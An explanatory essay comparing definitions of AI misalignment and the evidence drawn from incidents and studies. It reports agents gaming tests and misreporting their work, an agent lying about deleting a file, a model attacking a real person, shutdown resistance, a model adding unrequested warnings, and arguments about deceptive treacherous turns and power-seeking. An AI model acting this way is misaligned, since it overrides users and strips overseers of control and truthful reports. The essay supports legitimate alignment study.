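Dai and Christiano disagreed partly about whether a system must succeed or only try. They also disagreed about whether it should serve what people ask for or their true goals, meaning what people would want if they properly understood themselves and their situation. Combining these two questions gives four possible standards, and an imaginary assistant that does a woman's shopping meets some of them but not others.

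| What the assistant does | Intends to do what she asks | Does what she asks | Intends to serve her true goals | Achieves her true goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads her list while trying to help, and buys apples instead of oranges | Aligned | Misaligned | Aligned | Misaligned |
| Buys the cigarettes she asks for, with no regard for her deeper wish to quit | Aligned | Aligned | Misaligned | Misaligned |
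| Leaves out the cigarettes to help her quit, and she does | Misaligned | Misaligned | Aligned | Aligned |
| Aims only to earn a commission, and happens to buy what she asked for and needs | Misaligned | Aligned | Misaligned | Aligned |

An engineer who tests only what the assistant delivers would never find the fault in the last row. The two standards based on outcomes have a different weakness, which is that they don't separate alignment from capability. For example, better eyesight would fix the fault in the first row. A defender of outcome alignment has acknowledged this weakness, and he suggests counting research as alignment work to the extent that it makes outcomes more desirable without making them harder for a system to bring about.

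Christiano's position doesn't fit neatly into the first column. When Dai questioned him, he said that by "want" he meant an idealised wish that is hard to define, and that adding "truly" would not change his meaning. An assistant that leaves out the cigarettes may therefore be doing what the woman wants in his sense, if she would want that on reflection. Dai replied that most people take "want" to mean what somebody currently thinks they want, and would continue to be confused.

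Later usage suggests that he was right. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines alignment as building machines that faithfully try to do what we want, "or what we ought to want them to do", wording that the French AI safety centre CeSIA attributes to Christiano in its textbook. The quoted phrase moves the definition towards true goals. A contributor to the forum thread *Intent alignment seems incoherent* reports a change in the opposite direction, saying that people now use "intent alignment" to mean following one person's short-term instructions. The blog post *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* explains intent alignment as the AI *behaving* as intended, which leaves out trying and is close to the behavioural sense that Christiano wanted to avoid.

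### Cooperation for pay

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, has pointed out that a system might try to do what its operator wants for very different reasons. It might share the operator's values, or it might cooperate because it gets something in return. He imagines an AI system that cares only about making paperclips. A person hires it, it does the job well, and it spends its wages on paperclips. Both are better off, and while it is working, it fits Christiano's definition of an aligned system. Yet in the interview with Filan, Christiano describes a system that wants paperclips while humanity wants to flourish as the stereotypical case of misalignment.

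Barnett thinks people's views on how hard alignment is depend largely on which of these they have in mind. If systems must share human values, the match may have to be nearly perfect, because a very capable system can turn a slight difference into an enormous loss. Cooperation only requires conditions in which trade and contracts benefit everyone. He is fairly optimistic about that, because AI systems that could own property and earn money would have little reason to risk a violent takeover. They would also have a reason to support laws that protect the weak, since newer models will make them obsolete in turn. Pessimists reply that systems far more intelligent than people would gain nothing by trading with them.

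In the paperclip example, the system stops trying to do the job if the person stops paying. By Christiano's definition it has then become misaligned, though its code, training and values have not changed. An engineer would find no new defect in it, which also makes it harder to say what kind of thing misalignment is. Requiring shared values would avoid this problem, but many reliable human employees would then count as misaligned with their employers.

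### Finding out what a system is trying to do

The main weakness of the narrow sense is that there is no agreed way to tell what a trained model is trying to do. Christiano called his definition "extremely imprecise" and said it was unclear how to apply words like "intention" or "motive" to an AI system. He rejects the idea that a system is trying to achieve whatever its training rewarded, because evolution optimised human beings for reproductive fitness and they don't generally aim to maximise it. He hoped that research would eventually reveal a more precise concept, which is reasonable when choosing what to study but gives little help to someone who has to judge a system now.

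Language models provide some evidence that the word "trying" refers to something. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* gives the example of GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI trained only to predict text. If a user typed the French for "strawberry" and "orange", followed by the English word "apple", GPT-3 would probably continue with "pomme". But it didn't follow instructions, so users had to find clever ways of setting up each task. Further training made later models follow instructions, using abilities that were mostly there already, so something other than ability had changed. Calling it a motive may be too generous, and the post itself puts "wanted" in quotation marks.

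The philosopher Leonard Dung proposed a more practical approach in a 2023 article in *Synthese*. He counts a system as misaligned when its goals differ from the ones its designers meant it to have, so the designers take the place of Christiano's operator. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes his definition as pluralist because the comparison can concern goals, values or an objective function. Dung takes his undemanding idea of a goal from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system has a goal if attributing that goal to it helps people predict, understand or control its behaviour. Such a system usually seeks the same state in many situations and returns to it after a disturbance, which people can observe without looking inside it.

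Dung distinguishes alignment from obedience, since a person who does what somebody wants under coercion is not thereby aligned with them. He also distinguishes misalignment from inability, since a chess program that loses to mediocre players may be playing to win as best it can. To find real cases of misalignment, he therefore looks for bad behaviour that a lack of ability can't explain, much as OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex, its code-writing model, had done.

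Dung's clearest case is a system that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, with the game's score as its reward. The system found a spot where it could circle indefinitely, hitting targets and crashing into a wall and another boat, and it scored more than it could have by racing. Dung argues that this was harder than racing, and that a weaker system might not have found this strategy and would have raced as intended. Greater ability made the behaviour worse, which is strong evidence that the system was pursuing something other than winning.

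He also calls the January 2023 version of ChatGPT misaligned. It once insisted that 47 was larger than 64, and it could be coaxed into racist statements. One of his arguments is that small changes to a request, such as adding a phrase about thinking step by step, improve a model's answers, so the model must already have had the ability. This argument is less convincing, because a student who gets a sum wrong, then gets it right when the teacher says "check your work", was presumably trying both times. If misalignment includes every error that a better prompt would have prevented, the term again covers a large share of ordinary mistakes. The racist statements fit his account better, because avoiding them takes no extra skill.

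Researchers can also change what a system knows about people's wishes and see whether its behaviour changes. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a test of this sort on the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The research organisation Palisade Research had built a staged task in which models sometimes resisted being shut down, and one explanation was that they were pursuing their own survival. The Google DeepMind team read the model's reasoning and concluded that it was misguidedly trying to finish what it saw as its main task. When they stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting. Similarly, an assistant that had bought apples by mistake would change its behaviour once told that the operator wanted oranges.

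Critics have suggested instead that the model did see staying on as useful, but not useful enough to override an explicit order. Heavier training on long tasks might strengthen that motive. A system concealing its aims would also obey a clear order while people were watching. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a strong drive to survive in that one setting, but much weaker evidence about what the model tries to do in general. *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) proposes testing the effect of being watched by telling a model that its developer's researchers will monitor it closely and checking whether it misbehaves less.

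*Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* describes a remaining difficulty it calls "the assurance problem". When developers call a model aligned, they mean that it seems so to them, and they have no convincing proof. The post treats this as separate from alignment, since a system may be trying to help whether or not anyone can show it. Großmann cites a 2026 result by Agarwal that a finite number of observations can't, in general, certify an alignment property over an unlimited range of inputs. This also applies to the behavioural sense of misalignment, because nobody can test every input. But one deleted database is enough to show that a system departed from what its developer wanted, though it seldom shows what the system was trying to do.

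## Misalignment as knowingly going against intent

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from very capable AI, gives a third definition. A system is misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, whatever it is trying to do. An agent that deletes a colleague's files to free up disk space may want only to finish its task, but it is misaligned in this sense if it knows that its developer would object. Rohin Shah, the lead author, had earlier defended Christiano's definition.

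Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment from three other sources of harm. In misuse, a user deliberately gets the system to do something harmful. In a mistake, the system doesn't realise that it is causing harm. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, and changing only one of them would not have prevented the harm. These categories can overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it steal a copy of itself.

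The plan separates misalignment from mistakes because they need different countermeasures. Mistakes come from a lack of ability or information, so testing, ordinary safety engineering and making the system more capable can prevent most of them. But greater capability makes a system more dangerous if it knowingly works against its developer. For misalignment, the plan therefore recommends better training, monitoring the system and restricting its access, as a company might with an employee it doesn't trust.

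### What counts as knowing

Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" to cover much more than a system that recognises its developer's wishes and defies them. In their more precise version, harmful behaviour is misaligned if the harm has an "intrinsic" reason that the designers would not endorse. A reason is intrinsic if the system could in principle predict it, so it must be present in the system or in the process that trained it. The system doesn't have to be able to put the reason into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small program that detects it in the numbers the system computes while producing an answer. Shah and colleagues compare this to unconscious biases, which can affect a person's decisions without the person being able to describe them.

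An extrinsic reason lies in the system's surroundings. Suppose an assistant makes a joke that would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral and nobody has told the assistant. The harm depends on a fact the assistant doesn't have, so Shah and colleagues call the joke a mistake.

They divide intrinsic reasons into incorrect inputs to training, such as bad data or a faulty reward, and flawed cognition, such as a false belief or an unwanted internal goal. One of their examples is a loan model that rejects more applicants from a minority group because part of it responds to their protected status. Sycophancy is another, so by this test the April 2025 version of ChatGPT was misaligned whether or not it contained any representation of OpenAI's disapproval of flattery.

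In one example, trainers reward a stock-trading system for making money and punish it when they catch it trading on inside information. The system may come to "honestly believe" its trades are legitimate, perhaps because it forgets the fraud. Shah and colleagues still call it misaligned. Their plan relies on overseers learning everything the system "knows", in this broad sense, and checking whether they endorse its outputs. If sincere belief were an excuse, training could make a system count as aligned by making it unaware of what it was doing.

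### Whether the definition excludes bugs

The online shop's four-line program overcharged on orders of exactly £50 because a programmer had typed `>` instead of `>=`. This error seems to count as an intrinsic reason, because it was inside the program, caused a small harm, and was not something the program's designers would have endorsed. The program doesn't need to be able to predict anything itself, because Shah and colleagues allow an outside probe to do the predicting. A probe for this program would be trivial, since the program is about to overcharge whenever the value of `total` in memory is 50.

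The navigation app that stranded drivers in the snow is a mixed case. Its failure to add up all seven diversions it had on record was intrinsic, while its lack of data from the blocked road was extrinsic.

Shah and colleagues would probably answer that they are writing about large models that learn from data, so the shop's program is outside their scope. That is fair, but it means that the plan's scope, rather than its test of knowledge, excludes ordinary bugs. Bugs in training software are still within that scope. If a programmer accidentally types a minus sign in the code that computes the reward, and the model learns to do the opposite of what everyone wanted, the model has received an incorrect input to training and is misaligned because of a typing error.

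The broad test also works poorly for failures caused by lack of ability. Shah and colleagues class an AI system's advice to put glue on pizza to make the cheese stick as a mistake, because the system had failed to recognise a sarcastic post. But the sarcasm was in the text and the model failed to spot it, so by the letter of the test the failure looks as intrinsic as the loan model's bias.

Many readers take "knowingly" in its everyday sense. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Google's Safety Plan*, calls the four areas "a taxonomy of fault" and summarises misalignment as the AI having behaved badly "on purpose". He objects that none of the areas clearly covers harm that occurs when the AI does exactly what a person asked and the person was wrong. Google DeepMind's overview diagram encourages the everyday reading by giving the key driver of misalignment as "The AI is an adversary", a description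 that doesn't fit a biased loan model.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an AI Alignment Forum post about investigating suspicious behaviour, explicitly uses the narrower notion. It borrows Shah and colleagues' terms but counts an action as misalignment if the system "knew it violated user intent, but proceeded anyways". Several cases would be classified differently under this notion.

| Case | Broad notion of knowledge | Narrow notion of knowledge |
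|---|---|---|
| An assistant gives answers it recognises as false, and they fool its overseers | Misalignment | Misalignment |
| A trading system sincerely believes that its fraud is legitimate | Misalignment | Mistake |
| A loan model is biased against a minority group | Misalignment | Mistake, unless it recognises that people would object |
| An assistant jokes with a user who is at a funeral, which it hasn't been told | Mistake | Mistake |
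| The shop's program overcharges by £4 | Misalignment, if the program is in scope | Ordinary bug |

The narrow notion excludes the shop's program because the program has no representation of what anyone wants. It excludes bugs much better than the broad notion does, but it also excludes the self-deceived trader, whom Shah and colleagues had good reason to include. The post also refers to the user's intent instead of the developer's. Taken literally, this means an assistant would be misaligned if it followed its developer's rules and refused to help a user build a bomb, because it would knowingly be going against the user's intent.

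### How researchers sort real cases

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and tendencies, uses a criterion close to the narrow notion. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which AI agents took steps "clearly against the user's intention". METR compiled the catalogue for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

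METR scores each incident on two scales, overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent *knowingly* went beyond its intended scope. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives examples such as breaking out of an isolated test environment or using resources the agent was not meant to have. Deception covers the steps the agent took to avoid detection or conceal its actions, and the report's examples include lying to users and erasing evidence. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent.

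Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

These numbers don't show how often agents misbehave. METR took 18 incidents from its own tests, where it found more than 100 cheating solutions and chose the ones that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Another 24 came from public documents, and companies supplied two anonymously. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, account for 21 of the public incidents, which may only mean that Anthropic discloses more. METR left out tests designed to provoke misaligned behaviour. It used Claude Opus 4.7 to score incidents within each tier, although seven of them came from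 that model's own system card.

The evidence that an agent acted knowingly also varies. METR has full records of its own tests, but it notes that public accounts of incidents often contain very little information. For those incidents, the claim that an agent knew what it was doing depends largely on the company's description.

METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived to complete the task or appear to complete it. It was not aware of any agent taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The knowledge-based sense of misalignment differs most from Christiano's when an agent breaks a rule to get the user's job done. Such an agent may be trying to do what the user wants, which would make it aligned in his sense, but it is misaligned in the knowledge-based sense if it knows that the user would not accept the method.

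Palisade Research, which built the shutdown test described earlier, asked the public for examples instead. It received 295 submissions between 5 August and 9 September 2025 and awarded prizes to nine (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025, *Misalignment Bounty*). The researchers ran an agent based on OpenAI's o3 on each submission, used a language model to look for "genuine misalignment" in the records of these runs, and then reviewed the examples themselves.

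A case had to meet eight criteria. It had to cause real harm or an ethical violation, arise without contrived prompts, fit what AI can do now or soon, and not assume impossible events. It also had to present a threat that non-experts could grasp, be explainable in two or three sentences, be new, and have "viral potential". Several of these criteria concern publicity, and none concerns what the agent knew. Contributors could also revise their prompts until the agent misbehaved. The nine winners therefore show that such behaviour is possible, but they vary in how well they show that the agent knew it was going against intent.

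In one winning case, the agent had to guess a number between one and a million. It read the source code of the program that checked its guesses, which contained the number and a warning that a correct first guess would look like cheating. The agent guessed 500,000, then submitted the right number and reported that it had used a binary search. It later said it had made the wrong guess "to avoid looking suspicious". In another case, the prompt told the agent to report and stop if it found data with a certain warning marker. It opened a file containing the marker twice and carried on for eight more steps. The published steps don't show whether the agent ignored the marker or failed to notice it.

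*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) applies the term "misaligned" to single actions by agents that operate a computer through its screen. An action is aligned if it meets three conditions, and misaligned if it fails any of them. The agent must take the action to serve the user's instruction, not some other instruction, such as one an attacker has hidden in a web page. The action must not have unauthorised or undesired consequences. And it must be one that can reasonably be seen as contributing to the user's task. An inefficient, exploratory or unsuccessful action, such as looking for a file in the wrong folder, can still be aligned if it is a genuine attempt to help.

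This excludes many ordinary failures without any need to investigate what the agent knew. But the second condition brings some of them back, because Ning and colleagues count harm that an agent causes inadvertently through poor reasoning. Shah and colleagues would class much of that harm as mistakes. Annotators labelled 1,000 of the 2,264 actions in the dataset misaligned. In 562 of these the agent followed an attacker's instructions, in 210 it did unintended harm, and in 228 it did something irrelevant to the task.

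Accidental harm was too rare to collect in large numbers, so Ning and colleagues created examples. They gave an agent a separate task, such as deleting a particular file, and spliced the resulting actions into the record of a harmless task. The agent that deleted the file was following an instruction, but in the spliced record it appears to have departed from its task. The three annotators agreed closely on the labels, which suggests that people can apply the test consistently. However, they were judging how an action compares with the user's request, which doesn't require knowing the agent's reasons.

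### Evidence that a model knew

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators usually begin by reading it. Sometimes the reasoning seems to settle whether a model knowingly went against its developer's intent. For example, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 recognised that the activity was outside their task and joined in anyway. In other cases, the reasoning shows that a model knew some relevant fact, but not that it knew its developer would object.

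Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave five models 20 small coding tasks in which one of the five tests contradicted the written specification. They told the models to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also made passing every test the condition for acceptance. Two Claude models never cheated. GPT-5.6 and models from Qwen and DeepSeek cheated in 65% to 86% of episodes, either by editing the tests or by adding code just for the contradictory one. These models recognised the conflict in their reasoning 95% of the time, but clearly disclosed it in their reports only 27% of the time.

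Although this looks like knowing misconduct followed by silence, the models may not have known which instruction mattered more to the developer. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification took priority over the tests, the cheating stopped in all 280 new episodes. The models had certainly seen that the instructions conflicted, though, and an honest report would have mentioned the problem whether or not they knew which instruction took priority.

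Written reasoning can also be a poor guide to what caused an action. Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that*, studied a model that was supposed to improve a company's pitch to investors. It often added warnings instead, after reading that the company's main client used the company's product to monitor an ethnic minority. The model cited many motives at once, and ethics was not the one it cited most often. Yet removing the ethical content from the documents had the largest effect of any single change, reducing the warnings from 65% of runs to 35%.

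A case from July 2026 is harder still. The UK AI Security Institute gave seven models internet access for a security test and turned off some of their safeguards. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute found 19 actions outside the test's intended scope, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In one run, Mythos 5 attacked a real software maintainer while stating that the person was simulated.

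If we take that statement at face value, the attack was a mistake. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) gives strong reasons to doubt the statement. When investigators separately described the situation to Mythos 5 and asked about it, the model often said the attack would harm a real person. It sometimes attacked even when told in its instructions that the maintainer was real and that it should not attack them. It also called the maintainer simulated more often as a task went on, although it had found no new evidence. The investigators call this "motivated reasoning".

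By the broad notion, Mythos 5 knew that the maintainer was real, because that information was available to it. The narrow notion gives no clear answer, because the model said one thing while working and another when questioned. People deceive themselves too, but *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns of a further complication with models, which may be "split-brained", with one part driving an action while another represents a negative judgement of it. Asking a model whether an action would be wrong can show that it has the relevant knowledge, but not that it used that knowledge when it acted.

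Asking a model what it did, or what it would do, is less reliable. The number-guessing agent admitted its trick, but another winner of the Misalignment Bounty did not stay consistent. It created a file in a forbidden folder and listed the file in its closing message to the user, then deleted it. When questioned, it did not mention the file and claimed that it had taken care to avoid the folder. In Ozer and Nti's study, GPT-5.6 never endorsed a shortcut when asked about hypothetical dilemmas, but cheated in 86% of the coding episodes.

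Training can make such answers more or less reliable. *Emergently Misaligned Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness* (2026) reports that models that had become more misaligned through further training described themselves as more harmful, so their answers were informative. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models not to confess to their hidden behaviours when asked directly. A confession is therefore stronger evidence than a denial, though the model may make it up to fit the question.

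Concealment is often better evidence, because a system that hides an action presumably expects someone to object to it. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* describes an agent that accidentally saw the correct answer to a problem, then widened the margin of error in its own answer so that the result would not look "implausibly tight". Researchers also found internal activity in the model associated with "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Examining internal activity in this way is close to the kind of probe Shah and colleagues have in mind, and it is useful because it doesn't depend on what the model writes.

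But an agent can conceal its actions in response to instructions. The prompt in the number-guessing case said that judges would read only the agent's report and that any admission of cheating would disqualify it. The agent still knew that it was breaking the rules, but its false report is weak evidence of what it would do without that prompt.

A lack of concealment is also hard to interpret. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an investigation in which the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to a software project and save its changes. The project already contained many errors, and the check blocked the model from saving until somebody fixed them. In 13% of runs the model bypassed the check, violating its instructions, and it often remarked that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

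The investigators first tested whether the shortcut was intentional. When they reduced the number of errors, the model took the shortcut less often, as one would expect if it was avoiding effort. When they asked what someone else should do in the same position, it never said to leave the errors alone. They then tested whether the model knew it was going against the user's wishes by letting it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. If it had something to hide, it should have chosen a narrower review more often after taking a shortcut, but it didn't.

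They concluded that the model was avoiding effort and found no substantial evidence of misalignment in the narrow sense. They were cautious because the model might have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice, or been unwilling to hide what it had done. *Model Incrimination*, the research paper behind the post, treats written reasoning as a source of hypotheses and relies on several independent experiments that point to the same explanation. Such experiments require access that outsiders rarely have. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data.

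## Misalignment as pursuit of the wrong goal, with or without hostility

On a fourth view, a system is misaligned if it was pursuing the wrong goal, whether or not it knew that anyone would object. Kimi K2 Thinking might be misaligned in this sense for skipping the automatic check to avoid effort, if its makers never meant it to have that goal.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that arises "specifically in virtue of problems with an AI system's objectives". If a system designed to make money on the stock market buys a share that then falls, the loss is unintended, but the behaviour is not misaligned if the system was trying to make money and misjudged the share. Carlsmith compares misaligned behaviour to a heat-seeking missile pursuing the wrong target, and contrasts it with a nuclear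 plant melting down. Misaligned behaviour is also more like an employee stealing from the company than an employee giving a bad presentation.

Unlike Christiano's, this definition doesn't require a system to have any idea of what its operator wants. A cleaning robot that just pursues clean floors can be aligned, and it doesn't have to share its owner's politics. Carlsmith calls a system "fully aligned" if no physically possible input would lead it to misaligned behaviour, and "practically aligned" if none of the inputs it will actually receive would. This distinction helps classify Barnett's imaginary worker, which does its job well but only to buy paperclips. If the worker would start stealing when its pay stopped, it isn't fully aligned, but it may be practically aligned as long as it keeps getting paid.

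Carlsmith admits that he has no rigorous way to attribute behaviour to a system's objectives instead of something else, and he doubts that the distinction is always deep. Even his stock-market example is complicated, because a system that has its predictions backwards would serve its designer better if it were trying to *lose* money. Anyone who says its objective was fine has to consider its aims and beliefs together and judge what the designer had in mind.

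### Two ways to fail at CoinRun

Early experiments with game-playing agents give the distinction some support. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the CoinRun experiment described earlier, in which the agent often ran past the coin after researchers moved it. The reward was correct, since the agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The researchers counted it as a failure of capability if the agent died or got stuck, and as goal misgeneralisation if it missed the coin but reached the end of the level, because it had then played well but headed for the wrong place.

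The researchers then tested whether the agent had learned to head for the wall at the right-hand end of the level, where the coin had always been in training, or simply to move right. They made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through all 114 times it reached it, which suggests that it was moving right. But another part of the same system, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, so speaking of "the agent's goal" is a simplification even in this small system.

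A success rate can hide this kind of fault. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that a standard agent, trained on 100,000 levels, still got the coin in 59% of test levels. But a baseline agent got it in 55.5%, since a player can run into the coin by accident. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a mathematical test. It takes the path that a system follows in a new environment and compares two explanations of it. On one, the system is an "agent" heading for some goal, and the probability of the path is an average over all the goals it might have:

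P(path | agent) = Σ P(path | goal) × P(goal)

One test compares two explanations of a system's behavior. Either the system is an agent pursuing a goal, or it is a "device" that follows some rule without aiming at anything. If the system earns little reward and the agent explanation makes its path more probable, it has the wrong goal. On sample paths through a small grid, the test gave a 99.99% probability that the system was an agent when the path led to the target's old position, and 7% when the path got stuck after a change of starting point. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments, so it is little help with a chatbot.

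In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made a single agent fail in two ways. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot around the obstacles and kept losing points, scoring worse than if it had done nothing.

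Their definition of a goal requires only that a system's behaviour look like performing some task well. The system needs no inner representation of a goal and no desire to achieve it, so the definition includes some harmless cases. The researchers gave Gopher, a language model, ten example dialogues about sums with two unknown values, in which the model asked the user for each value before answering. When a user then asked for 6 + 2, Gopher replied, "What's 6?" The researchers describe its wrong goal as asking at least one question before giving an answer. An engineer could just as well call this a bug caused by unrepresentative examples. People who think misalignment is a distinct kind of danger therefore need to explain what further dangers a goal can create.

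### What a goal adds to a fault

A capable system with the wrong goal might acquire resources, obstruct people trying to correct it, and behave correctly only during inspections. Making it more capable might also make it better at pursuing that goal. A broken calculator that shows 5 for 2 + 2 does none of these things, and a faster processor would only make it show 5 sooner.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) explains the effect of greater ability by describing a system with two learned parts. One predicts the outcome of each possible action, and the other scores the predicted outcomes. The system chooses the action whose predicted outcome scores best. If its predictions are poor, it acts clumsily, and improving them helps. But if the scoring is wrong, better predictions may not help and can make things worse, because the system gets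 better at reaching outcomes that it should have scored low.

For Ngo and colleagues, a system has a goal if it consistently chooses its actions by predicting whether they will lead to certain favoured outcomes. This is more demanding than the definition that covers Gopher's question, and it isn't clear that the CoinRun agent meets it. Ngo and colleagues expect such goals to carry over to situations unlike those in training. Their example is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that learned to follow instructions in English and then also followed them in French. That was welcome, but an unwanted goal might carry over just as well.

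A goal can also give a system a reason to acquire resources and resist correction. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argues that some things are useful for almost any final goal, so intelligent agents with very different goals would probably seek the same means. He calls this "instrumental convergence". An agent can usually do more for its goal if it keeps running and nobody replaces that goal, so it has a reason to resist being shut down or having its goal changed, even if it places no value on its own survival. Bostrom prefers not to call this a "drive". He points out that people have no drive to fill in tax returns, but do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of other things they want.

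Simple systems provide some evidence of this. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where it earned a reward only for opening chests, each of which used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, though half of the keys were useless. It had learned to pursue keys for their own sake, rather than just as a means of opening chests. Carlsmith cites an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of agents played hide and seek. They earned rewards only for hiding or finding, but learned to take control of blocks and ramps and lock them in place. He warns that the environment was very simple and that it is unclear how much the agents planned.

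Carlsmith regards instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could turn out to be false. He imagines a system that runs an electricity grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of them during certain storms. The system is misaligned and could do a lot of harm, but it doesn't threaten humanity's future unless it tries to hack into more computers or stop engineers from taking it off the grid. Critics point out that most people don't seem to seek power. Carlsmith replies that few people devote themselves to founding a billion-dollar company, because the odds are poor, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. A very capable system might find power similarly easy to get. He still lists instrumental convergence among the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

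The most troubling difference from the calculator is that an AI system might adapt to the tests meant to find its fault. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves cooperatively while it is weak and acts on its own goal once it is strong enough. Its engineers would see its behaviour improve steadily until then. Bostrom suggests that a system might even malfunction on purpose, in a way that reassures its engineers. They would examine the malfunction, believe they had learned something, and put more trust in the system's successor, which might have a similar goal.

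Ngo and colleagues give two reasons why such a system would behave well in training. People would be more likely to trust it and use it, and training would be less likely to change its goal, since training reinforces whatever scores well. A system that deceives strategically can pass every test its engineers devise. Engineers are used to dangerous machines such as aeroplanes and nuclear plants, but Carlsmith notes that these never try to appear safer than they are. He thinks the closest comparison may be computer security, where engineers have to anticipate an adversary.

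Yet a system can adapt to a test without having any goal. Carlsmith recounts an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who was evolving simulated organisms and wanted to limit how fast they replicated. Ofria measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop replicating in the test environment but kept replicating outside it. He made the test harder to recognise, and they evolved to replicate fast only some of the time, so some slipped through. No organism needed to plan this, because Ofria's procedure deleted those that failed the test and kept those that happened to pass. Training that repeatedly penalises whatever testers catch could have a similar effect on an AI system.

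The CoinRun agent differs from the calculator mainly in that it skillfully went to the wrong place. Nothing in the experiment suggests that it resisted retraining, and placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The argument that misalignment differs in kind from a bug therefore applies to systems that can plan, understand their own situation and have goals that extend beyond the present task. In simpler systems, a wrong goal looks more like one kind of fault among many.

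### Whether the system has to be hostile

None of these arguments depends on the system being hostile. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) introduced the example of an extremely intelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It resists any attempt to change that goal and turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom used the example to show that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. The catastrophe begins with what an engineer would call a bug, because well-meaning programmers gave the machine its goal by mistake.

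Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) that an AI could harm people without hostility. "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," he wrote, but you are made of atoms that it can use for something else. In a later exchange quoted by the economist Bryan Caplan (2016), Yudkowsky said that leaving people alive has an opportunity cost for a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. Even an indifferent machine would therefore have a reason not to leave people alone. The forum post *But why would the AI kill us?* adds that living things contain a lot of energy, which such a machine could use.

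A system could do terrible harm while pursuing a goal that sounds kind. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a system whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it does this by answering questions helpfully, being charming and earning money. Later it finds that implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably.

Bostrom thinks people imagine hostility because they attribute human motives to things that don't have them, as when a driver says the car didn't want to start. He borrows an example from Yudkowsky about old science-fiction magazines, whose covers sometimes showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists apparently didn't consider whether an alien would find a human woman attractive.

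Some journalists reported this argument accurately but used the images that Bostrom was trying to get rid of. Angela Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, opens by mentioning "an evil robot overlord", then explains that the danger doesn't necessarily come from evil motives. An article republished by Innovation Toronto makes the same point under the headline *Frankenstein's paperclips*. Miles Brundage, in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, complained that Bostrom's ideas were often mischaracterised. By 2026, headline writers were applying such language to real incidents. Scientific American titled its report on the UK AI Security Institute's tests *AI agents went rogue again*. "Rogue" suggests an agent that has thrown off control, though not necessarily an evil one. That is a stronger claim than saying the agent acted outside the scope of a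 test.

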